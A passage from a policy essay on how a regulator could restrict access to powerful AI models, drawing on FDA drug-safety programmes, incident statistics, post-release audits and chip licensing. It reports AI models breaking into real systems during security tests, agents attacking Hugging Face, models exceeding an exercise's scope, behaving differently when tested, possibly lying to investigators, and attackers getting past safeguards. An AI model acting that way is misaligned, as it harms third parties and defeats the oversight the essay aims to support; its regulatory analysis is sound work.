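| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks to test an organisation's security | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals can apply only for the first tier. For the other two, organisations must declare that they run background checks and replace their access keys at least every seven days. These measures address dishonest employees and stolen logins, which vetting alone would miss. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console goes over its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Every tier forbids some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

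OpenAI began with broader access than Anthropic. In April 2026, it added tiers to its programme for verified defenders, while Anthropic was admitting only about 40 organisations (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). OpenAI became more cautious after its models attacked Hugging Face in July. It planned to give only a handful of partners the most advanced hacking abilities of its next model, Astra (Fortune, 2026).

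OpenAI's current programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is open to individuals and organisations, and it reduces refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol. Only organisations approved for Daybreak Red get fewer refusals on the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. The extra access is off by default, so an administrator must enable it for particular staff or projects. Customers may not pass it on to their own customers.

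Both companies let the public use their strongest general models with filters, and remove some filters for people they have checked. A regulator could adopt this structure quickly, but it would have to add public criteria and a way to challenge a refusal.

### Have restricted drugs become safer?

The FDA has much longer experience of limiting access to dangerous products. Since 2007, it has been able to require manufacturers to run a safety programme called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). In the strictest programmes, doctors, pharmacies or patients must enrol before anyone can prescribe, dispense or take the drug. *Don't sell out safety*, a defence of REMS, points out that such programmes let the agency approve drugs that it would otherwise reject as too dangerous.

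In January 2021, 51 drugs or classes of drugs had these stricter programmes, according to *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation*. The article notes that little is known about whether the programmes make drug use safer. Studies of individual drugs have found mixed results.

Fast-acting fentanyl is an opioid that the FDA approved only for cancer patients whose bodies already tolerate strong opioids. From March 2012, doctors, pharmacies, distributors and patients all had to enrol in a risk-management programme. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) examined Medicare prescriptions from 2010 to 2014. Prescribing fell by 27% when the programme began, started to rise about a year later, and eventually returned to its old level, though fewer doctors were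 writing the prescriptions.

The programme did better at reducing the most dangerous prescriptions, those to patients with no known tolerance. Before it began, these made up about 30% of first prescriptions. That share fell by about a fifth immediately and kept falling. But enrolling users did not keep them to the approved purpose. Over the period, 72% of all prescriptions went to patients without a cancer diagnosis that year, and Fleischman and colleagues found no significant change in that share in their main analysis.

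Restricting access can create a lot of work, as it does with the acne drug isotretinoin. The drug causes severe birth defects, so women who could become pregnant must report two forms of contraception and take a pregnancy test every month. If the patient or doctor misses a step, the pharmacy can't dispense the drug. This programme, iPLEDGE, replaced a less strict one in 2006. *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure* (Shin, Cheetham and colleagues, 2011) found no evidence that it significantly reduced the number of exposed pregnancies compared with the earlier programme, but the study had only 29 cases. Even if those had split evenly between two equal groups of patients, the true risk under iPLEDGE could have been anywhere from half to twice the earlier risk.

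The burden iPLEDGE places on patients is easier to see. *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex* (Charrow, Xia and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the records of 418 patients in Boston. About 9% started late and 8% interrupted treatment, most often because of missed tests, missed collection deadlines or trouble with the website. Interruptions affected 12% of non-white patients and 5% of white patients. Non-white patients also stopped early more often, but the records seldom gave iPLEDGE as the reason, and the study had no comparison group outside the programme.

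The FDA can also remove restrictions. In June 2025, it ended the programme for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells. Pharmacies had needed to confirm a patient's enrolment and blood tests before dispensing it. The FDA (2025) asked whether the risk had changed since it approved clozapine in 1989, and whether doctors now understood the risk and monitored their patients. It used 20 years of data from several health systems and heard from patients who had struggled to get the drug. The risk remained, but the agency decided enforced checks were no longer needed to manage it.

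A limit on access to an AI model should have a set date for reviewing whether the limit still prevents harm and what the people it excludes lose.

### What does a clean month prove?

Suppose 10,000 people use a model for a month without a serious incident. If each user has a probability p of causing one, the chance of a month with no incidents is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. A higher rate would have produced at least one incident more than 95% of the time, so 3 in 10,000 is the 95% upper bound on p. In general, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of user-months without an incident.

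| Clean user-months | 95% upper bound per user-month | Monthly incidents this would allow among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the trial can't show that. Collecting 3 million clean user-months would take 25 years with 10,000 users, or three months with a million.

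Requiring zero incidents also fails many good models. A model whose true rate is one incident per three million user-months, a third of the permitted rate, still has a 63% chance of at least one incident in a trial of 3 million user-months. The regulator could run a trial of 7.75 million user-months and allow up to three incidents. This gives the same 95% assurance that the rate is below one per million user-months, and the good model now passes 74% of the time.

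The calculation depends on four assumptions:

- **Every incident comes to light.** If the developer notices only one in ten, the true bound after the first trial is 3 in 1,000, or 3 million incidents a month among a billion users.
- **Incidents are independent.** One shared trick for getting past the safeguards could cause thousands in a day.
- **The model stays the same.** A new version or a new tool can make the old record much less useful.
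- **Later users resemble the first ones.** This is the least realistic assumption when the first users are vetted.

A limited trial without incidents is evidence about accidents and ordinary misuse, but it provides little evidence about whether the safeguards would stop a determined attacker, because the trial is unlikely to include one. Suppose one person in 100,000 would seriously misuse the model. A random group of 10,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including any attackers, and a vetted group has a smaller chance still. A billion users would include about 10,000 attackers.

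The regulator therefore needs separate tests by hired attackers. Heron's second stage requires that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeed. By the same rule of thumb, Northfield would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to show this.

### Rules for widening access

**Evidence.** For harms that grow with the number of users, the regulator can let the evidence set the size of the next stage. It first decides how many serious incidents a month it is willing to risk, T. The largest group it can then admit is:

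T × (clean user-months so far) ÷ 3

If T is 30, a clean month with 10,000 users justifies a move to 100,000. Access can grow tenfold after each clean month and reach a billion users after five. If T is 3, the first clean month justifies no growth. After that, access can at best double each month, so reaching a billion users would take about 18 clean months, longer than many models stay in use. The regulator would have to accept more risk, find better evidence or keep the number of users small, and it should say publicly which it has chosen.

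The formula doesn't suit a model that could help one person start an epidemic, because no number of such incidents is acceptable.

Each stage of access should have a minimum length, because some harms take time to appear. Three million users for one month and 250,000 users for a year produce the same number of user-months, but only the second trial could reveal a harm that takes six months to develop. Attackers also need time. Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards within days, but a subtler trick might take weeks to find. A minimum of 30 days per stage seems reasonable for a hosted model, with longer stages to detect dependence or slow-moving fraud. If victims usually take weeks to report an incident, the regulator should also leave the most recent weeks out of its count.

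A developer that has met every published criterion shouldn't have to wait indefinitely for a decision. Target review times alone don't prevent this. Anthropic, for example, aims to review Red Team applications in two weeks but warns that high demand has slowed reviews. The FDA has a firmer rule for a drug's first human trials, which a company may begin 30 days after applying unless the agency stops it.

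Access to an AI model could widen in the same way if the agency doesn't reply within, say, 14 days, but only if the developer can reverse the next stage. That period should start when the application is complete and stop if a serious incident occurs. Releasing weights, or giving access to abilities that could cause a catastrophe in a single use, should always require explicit approval, because the agency may fail to reply simply because it is overworked.

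The regulator should narrow access on weaker evidence than it needs to widen it, because a mistaken pause usually does less damage than a spreading harm. It can still set the trigger high enough that chance alone rarely sets it off. Suppose it has accepted one incident a month per 100,000 users, which is about ten a month for a model with a million users. Chance alone would produce 20 or more in about one month out of 300, so 20 incidents in a month could automatically return the model to the previous stage. One grave incident, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital, should be enough to do the same.

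If a feature fails and the developer can separate it from the rest of the model, the regulator should withdraw access only to that feature, much as California barred Waymo from freeways but left its city service running. The regulator should explain its decision within days and state what result would restore access, so that a temporary limit does not last for the life of the model.

### Who gets left out?

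Early access is commercially valuable. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies' new power to help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security companies whose smaller rivals had to wait.

Published criteria help but can still favour established firms. A small testing firm that lacks the usual credentials can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier by showing, among other things, that it has been registered for at least a year and employs two certified testers. A talented team that started six months ago can't use this route. Firms also need separate approval for each service they offer to clients.

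Countries face a similar problem. According to SiliconANGLE, the Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received Mythos in June. But Anthropic reviews every application for its highest tier together with the US government, so a foreign power company that wants to test its own grid may depend on American officials. This could make access harder for hospitals in countries with poor relations with Washington, even though they use much of the same software as American hospitals.

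A regulator can reduce this unfairness but can't remove it while access is scarce. It can reserve places for small firms and foreign public services, require written reasons for refusals, and let someone other than the developer hear appeals. It can also favour products like Claude Security, which give more people the fixes without giving them the model. Fixes to shared software help even those who had no access, as long as they install them. Anthropic has promised $35 million in credits for open-source security, which should spread the benefit further. Organisations with old or custom-built systems gain less, because nobody else is likely to check their code.

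### The defenders' head start

The main argument for giving defenders a model first is that they can repair flaws before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic reported in an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 2026. The company said progress now depended more on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch flaws than on finding them.

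Finding flaws protects people only if the flaws are then fixed. If defenders find 10,000 flaws and fix 2,000 before attackers get a comparable model, 8,000 remain open, and the list of them is worth stealing. Attackers can also discover a flaw by comparing the software before and after a patch, then target organisations that haven't updated.

Early access probably still gives defenders a head start, since without it the same flaws would have existed and defenders would have known about fewer of them. But the size of that head start is uncertain, because the count of flaws comes from the company that sells the model, and nobody has measured how many attacks the repairs prevented. A regulator that grants early access for this purpose should ask how many flaws have been fixed and how long each fix took to reach users. If most flaws are still open after three months, adding people to write and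 install patches would help more than adding organisations to find flaws.

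## What would a study required after approval have to show?

A study required after approval would have to show that the tests behind the approval predicted what happened once people used the model. Suppose hired attackers got past a model's safeguards once in 1,000 attempts before release. That figure is a surrogate endpoint, like tumour shrinkage in a drug trial. The regulator wants to know about crimes, accidents and benefits, so the study would have to measure one of those, or something much closer to them than the attackers' success rate.

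### Which outcome should the test predict?

| Concern | Test before release | Outcome to measure in use |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | How often hired attackers get past the safeguards | Share of real misuse attempts that get useful help |
| Accidents | Errors on prepared tasks | Serious faults per 10,000 pieces of work that customers accept |
| Loss of control | How often the model oversteps its instructions in simulations | Unauthorised actions per 10,000 hours of unsupervised work |
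| Benefit | Security flaws found in practice software | Flaws that customers repair, and how quickly |

Researchers studying loss of control can't wait for people to permanently lose control of an AI system, though that is the outcome that matters most. They have to count smaller oversteps, such as an agent using a password that nobody gave it. These are also surrogates, but they are closer to the real danger than a simulation is.

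The study should also test the argument that the approval was based on. In October 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. An approval based on limited capabilities needs a follow-up study of whether the models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Counting incidents wouldn't answer that question, because a weak model and a well-behaved one could both have none.

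A single model gives the regulator only one test score and one record of real use to compare. The regulator needs several such pairs to find out whether the test predicts misuse. If Northfield improves Heron's safeguards and the attackers' success rate in the test falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, real misuse should fall too. If it doesn't, later approvals shouldn't rely on that test.

### A completed example from breast screening

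A Swedish trial of AI in breast screening checked an early measure against a later outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, AI software scored each scan from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

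*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the standard group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that with all the women included, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, a clear difference, and that AI had cut the number of readings by 44%.

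But finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients. Some cancers grow too slowly to ever cause harm, and treating them does more damage than leaving them alone. The researchers therefore followed the women to count interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. If AI was finding cancers that would have caused harm, fewer interval cancers should have appeared.

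| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out a 20% increase, so it passed narrowly. The trial showed that AI could save a lot of work without missing many more cancers, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

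The rise in sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it looks. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, or 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) in the AI group. Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would have risen to about 78% because radiologists found more cancers at screening. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes as a sign of genuine benefit. It would take much longer to find out whether fewer women die.

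A filter on an AI model can create the same illusion. The requests it blocks are like the cancers found at screening, and the misuse it misses is like the interval cancers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to critics in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. This suggests that the threat is real, but a count of blocked attempts can't show how good the filter is. Misuse that gets past the filter may never come to light unless someone looks for it, unlike interval cancers, which are found when women develop symptoms.

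### Four ways to study a model in use

| Design | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised or stepped rollout | Benefits, common accidents and other frequent effects on users | Rare disasters, and harm to people outside the study |
| Incident surveillance | Rare events, and changes in their rate | Harms nobody notices, and what caused the ones they do |
| Repeated independent testing | New jailbreaks, and dangers that come with better scaffolding | What real users actually do |
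| Audits of sampled use | Misuse that the safeguards let through | Very rare misuse, and anything that happens after the answer |

In a stepped rollout, all participants eventually get the model, but in random order. Northfield could randomly divide 400 organisations into four groups of 100 and admit one group every four weeks. In week six, 200 organisations would have Heron and 200 would not, and researchers could compare how quickly they repaired security flaws. Randomly assigning whole organisations works better than assigning individuals, because colleagues share tools and answers. But if a hospital using Heron finds a flaw in shared software and this leads to a fix, hospitals without Heron benefit too, which makes the measured effect too small.

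**Surveillance.** A count of incidents means little unless the study also reports how many times an incident could have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in a set it had overlooked, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

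A developer that can choose its denominator after seeing the incidents can make almost any record look good. Three incidents in 141,000 is about 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million. The rates differ almost entirely because of the denominator. The larger search included huge numbers of transcripts in which the model probably had no internet access, so it couldn't have broken into anything. A fair rate would count only the runs with internet access.

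The case also shows that an absence of reports can mean little. METR (2026) drew some of its confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 from weeks of public use without a major incident. The fourth break-in, in January, involved an early version of the same model, and Anthropic did not discover it until August, after somebody went looking. The break-in happened in a test without the usual safeguards, so METR's statement about public use may still have been correct.

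Independent testers can rerun the same attacks every few months and add new ones. They can also test the model with its filters off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 with its filters off and with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. That suggests a true rate between 11% and 35% in that set-up. It doesn't give the rate among ordinary customers, who use the model with safeguards and mostly set it different tasks.

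**Audits.** Auditors can draw a random sample of requests that the safeguards allowed and check how many should have been blocked. To protect customers, software could first remove names and passwords, and the auditors could work on the developer's own servers and take away only totals. These protections matter a good deal for a model like Heron, because its transcripts describe unrepaired flaws in hospitals and banks. An audit has to start early. If a developer deletes requests after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in month nine can see only the last month of requests.

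Automated reviewers make it practical to check large samples, but they also miss some misuse. If a quick scan picks out 90% of misuse and a closer review recognises 80% of those cases, the two steps together find only 72%. Auditors can measure the share found by planting known cases of misuse in the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Have pre-release tests predicted real effects?

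Results from tests of hacking skill have matched findings on real software fairly well. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model can exploit known flaws. On this combined measure, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Anthropic's analyses of real software also showed that the model was much better than its predecessors at turning flaws into working attacks.

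The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. However, Project Glasswing's free model use probably also led people to search more, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

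A randomised rollout could separate the effect of the new model from the effect of funding. Half the organisations would get the new model and half an older one, all with the same budget. The regulator could then see how many additional repairs the new model produced, which it would need to know before letting more defenders use it.

Tests also stop measuring differences in capability once models score near the maximum. GPT-5.5 looked about as good as Mythos Preview on several benchmarks because both were near the maximum score, but harder benchmarks later showed a large gap. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had also reached their ceiling, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought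 the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A test may also be too easy because it leaves out the defences that matter. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But those tests could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the technology site Digit.

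Strong benchmark scores and enthusiastic users can both be misleading about a model's benefits, and a fairly small randomised study can reveal this. One of the clearest warnings came from METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced open-source programmers were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the figure is a poor guide to the effect of today's models.

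The evidence is weakest for loss of control. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report, so we don't know what a deeper investigation would have found. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field has no settled methods for measuring this risk, and that training may only have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Models can also behave differently when tested than in ordinary use. A regulator should therefore not accept a good alignment score as a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict safety, the standard that US law sets for drugs, until someone has shown that such scores have predictive value.

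### What Europe already requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains several follow-up duties for the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the part on safety and security agree to:

- monitor their models after release, for example through user feedback and incident reports
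- give enough independent evaluators free access to study the models
- report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days of learning of it, depending on the harm
- update their safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health.

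These duties would supply useful data, but they are not a confirmatory study, because the code doesn't require the company to name an outcome in advance, compare users with non-users or accept a pass mark. The code also lets a company skip the six-month update if it will release a more capable model within a month, which avoids paperwork on a model about to be superseded. If a regulator applied the same exception to studies, a company that released models often enough might never have to finish one.

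### When the model changes before the study ends

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. A new version arrived about every ten to twelve weeks, although a model may stay in service for a year or so. A nine-month study that began with Mythos 5 would still have had three months left in December, after two newer versions had come out.

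Even reviews take time. METR's review of automated research, published on 5 November, assessed Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, nearly four months earlier. Testing before release is quicker but has to be less thorough. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

The Swedish trial had this problem too. It used version 1.7 of its AI software, and version 2.1 was available before the trial had finished reporting. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the two versions on past mammograms from Norway. The new version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the old one. For interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, the figures were 44.5% for the new version and 45.0% for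 the old one. The update improved the early measure but not the results for interval cancers, so a regulator would have been wrong to assume that the newer version was better on both.

| The study follows | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | Everyone knows what the result applies to | The result may arrive after the version has gone | Questions that take weeks |
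| A model family | Evidence builds up from one version to the next | A more capable version may behave differently | Benefits, accidents and loss of control |
| A safeguard | The study can continue when the model changes | It says little about what happens if the safeguard fails | Misuse |

Developers already apply evidence from one model to others in the same family. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic meant its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to apply to future models within a stated scope. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as evidence about newer ones, but lists possible sudden changes with scale as a limitation. It is therefore reasonable for one study to cover a model and its small updates, provided the developer repeats the main tests on each version. A large jump in those results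 should trigger a new study.

A study could also cover a company over a fixed period, whatever models it is running. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that four participating companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR considers such periodic reviews more promising than testing one model at each release. They suit risks inside the developer particularly well, since its staff may use several models that the public never sees.

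Misuse is the risk best suited to a study of the safeguard. According to the commentary on Anthropic's August report, the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological threats that it had not noticed earlier. A gap like that can outlast several model versions, and a study that restarts with each new model could miss it every time. Regularly attacking the filter with planted requests that it should block would be much more likely to find the gap.

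### A draft requirement for Heron

Northfield's licence requires a study of how often real users get past Heron's safeguards. Misuse is the main worry with a model that finds security flaws, so the study would follow the safeguards through any changes of version. The regulator could write it like this:

1. **Outcome.** The study measures how often Heron gives usable help with forbidden work, such as attack code or a scan of someone else's software. The pass mark is fewer than 1 in 100,000 answered requests.
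2. **Sample.** Auditors draw 900,000 answered requests at random over six months, starting in month two. They also plant known cases, and their reviewers must find at least 90% of these. Northfield passes if the auditors confirm no more than three real cases.
3. **Deadline.** The regulator approves the plan before the first customer gets access. It receives results every month and the full report by the end of month nine.
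4. **Funder.** Northfield pays a fixed fee to the regulator, which chooses and pays the auditors.
5. **Publication.** The regulator publishes the plan before the study starts and the report within 30 days of receiving it. Only the regulator may remove details, and it must state whether they affected the conclusions.
6. **Failure.** If Northfield misses the pass mark, Heron returns to 20 organisations within a day and stays there until new safeguards pass a new study. If the report is late or the reviewers miss too many planted cases, Northfield may not widen access, and the permission ends after month twelve.

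The sample is large but manageable. It would be about 0.25% of six months' use if Heron ran at its limit of two million requests a day. If automated reviewers flagged 1% of the sample for people to read, people would read about 350 requests a week. A version of Heron only just bad enough to fail would have about a 4% chance of passing by luck.

Heron could pass and still give up to 20 forbidden answers a day. Many might be fairly harmless, such as helping a bank employee check a supplier's software without permission, but one could help somebody build a worm. The audit should therefore run alongside incident reports and repeated attacks by independent testers. A good sample result should not override the rule that one serious incident returns Heron to the previous stage.

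Separating the auditors from the developer matters because current arrangements give the developer a lot of control. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate concern about helping other developers move faster, and METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe what was missing. But readers can't check those conclusions without seeing the main evidence. By contrast, the Swedish breast screening trial had public and charitable funding, and the researchers published their results in a medical journal.

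Northfield would object that it could lose most of its customers over four bad answers in 900,000. The regulator could reduce that risk by letting the company ask for a larger sample before the study starts, so that one or two unlucky cases matter less. It should not let Northfield ask for more data after seeing a bad result. Drug companies could let their trials run late without losing sales, and an extension would give Northfield the same reason to wait.

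## How could a regulator check compliance and punish breaches?

A regulator can check most conditions on a hosted model if it can inspect the developer's records, test the live model without warning and receive reports from people who notice breaches. Fines are often a poor remedy when a developer is late with required studies, because it may earn far more during the delay than the fine. Setting an end date for the approval works better, because a developer that can't produce the evidence by then loses its income from the model.

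### What would show a breach?

Northfield's licence for Heron, the hypothetical model that finds security flaws, needs a different check for each condition:

| Condition | Evidence of a breach | How Northfield could hide it | Counter-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two million requests a day | Logs that exceed the cap | Leave requests out of the log | Compare the log with the computing time used |
| Listed organisations only | A customer who isn't on the list | Sell through a listed partner | Call customers at random |
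| Safeguards always on | Testers obtain attack code | Run stricter filters on the testers' accounts | Test through borrowed customer accounts |
| Incidents reported in three days | A victim or employee reports first | Decide that the incident wasn't serious | Define incidents by what happened, whatever the damage |
| No new tools or fine-tuning | An unapproved feature in service | Call it a routine repair | Compare the running version with the approved one |

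Usage records are reliable only if Northfield can't rewrite them unnoticed. Its software could give each entry a code calculated from that entry and the previous code, and send the latest code to the regulator every day. If Northfield later changed an old entry, the codes would no longer match those the regulator holds. This wouldn't reveal requests Northfield never logged, but those requests would still use computing time. If Heron's chips ran for 10,000 hours in a day and the logged requests account for only 8,000, Northfield has to explain the rest.

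Reading the records can be expensive. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face took six days instead of two and used about $400,000 of computing credits. An OpenAI model did most of the reading, which covered about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. At that rate, nearly $6 a message, the audit of 900,000 Heron requests would cost about $5 million, although a single request is usually much easier to judge than a conversation among agents.

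OpenAI supplied the computing credits, and the model that read the messages came from the same family as the agents under investigation. The investigators could not rule out that this model had lied to them. A regulator should pay for the computing from licence fees and have another company's model check some of the results.

Checking customers is cheaper. If 20 of Northfield's 400 customers had no right to use Heron, a regulator that called 60 at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of them.

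Testers need access to the model that customers use. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and a developer could similarly serve a safer model to an account it knows belongs to a regulator.

### What California's law can and can't verify

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement therefore depends on media reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

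Those sources of information have gaps. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law didn't cover the OpenAI hack. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify for whistleblower protection. The California Legislature also exempted incident reports from the public records law, which may make companies more candid but makes it harder for outsiders to notice that a report is missing.

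Northfield's licence could avoid these gaps by counting any entry into a system without its owner's permission as an incident. It could also protect contractors and billing staff, who may be the first to notice missing logs. It should set much heavier penalties for hiding an incident than for having one.

*Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), defends California's SB 53 as a critical first step. Under the law, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check their claims. The report argues that this produces evidence for later policy without locking in bad rules while AI is changing quickly. It also says California needs stronger evaluators and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

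That is a good argument for a transparency law, but a conditional approval needs stronger checks. The regulator has allowed an unproven model into use because of the conditions, so it can't wait for a journalist to discover a breach.

Compulsory audits would help, but California doesn't yet have them. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new laws. SB 813 creates a voluntary tier of state-approved auditors, and the other law will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to be audited. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

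The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire their promised auditors by 31 December 2026. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A licence should set one, and the regulator should be able to suspend auditors who overlook breaches planted to test them.

### Chips that need a licence

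Some researchers want to build enforcement into the chips that run AI. Under a scheme called offline licensing, a chip does a limited amount of work and then needs new permission. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the main parts, which would work roughly like this:

1. The regulator issues a digital licence that states how much computing a particular chip may do, and signs it with a secret key.
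2. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which sits in memory that nobody can change.
3. The chip measures its own work, for example by counting clock cycles or the energy it uses.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives another licence.

The regulator could deliver licences over a network or on a physical device. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls this a "controllable pause button", because a central authority could renew licences automatically in normal times but refuse to renew them in an emergency.

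The idea is still mostly theoretical. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) presents a minimal design that manufacturers could deliver through a firmware update, a change to the chip's built-in software. It estimates that existing chips could support the design within a year if they have three fairly common security features. A year later, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* still described research on such licences as "currently nascent".

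Congress is considering a more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are but would not make them stop working without a licence. The Semiconductor Industry Association called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

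The Commerce Department could also satisfy the bill with "periodic" inspections. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move incriminating chips before inspectors arrive. The same is true of visits to an AI developer.

More fundamentally, offline licensing alone can't enforce approval of a particular AI model, because a chip that counts its work can't detect whether it is running Heron or a weather forecast. The chip would also have to recognise approved weights and block all others.

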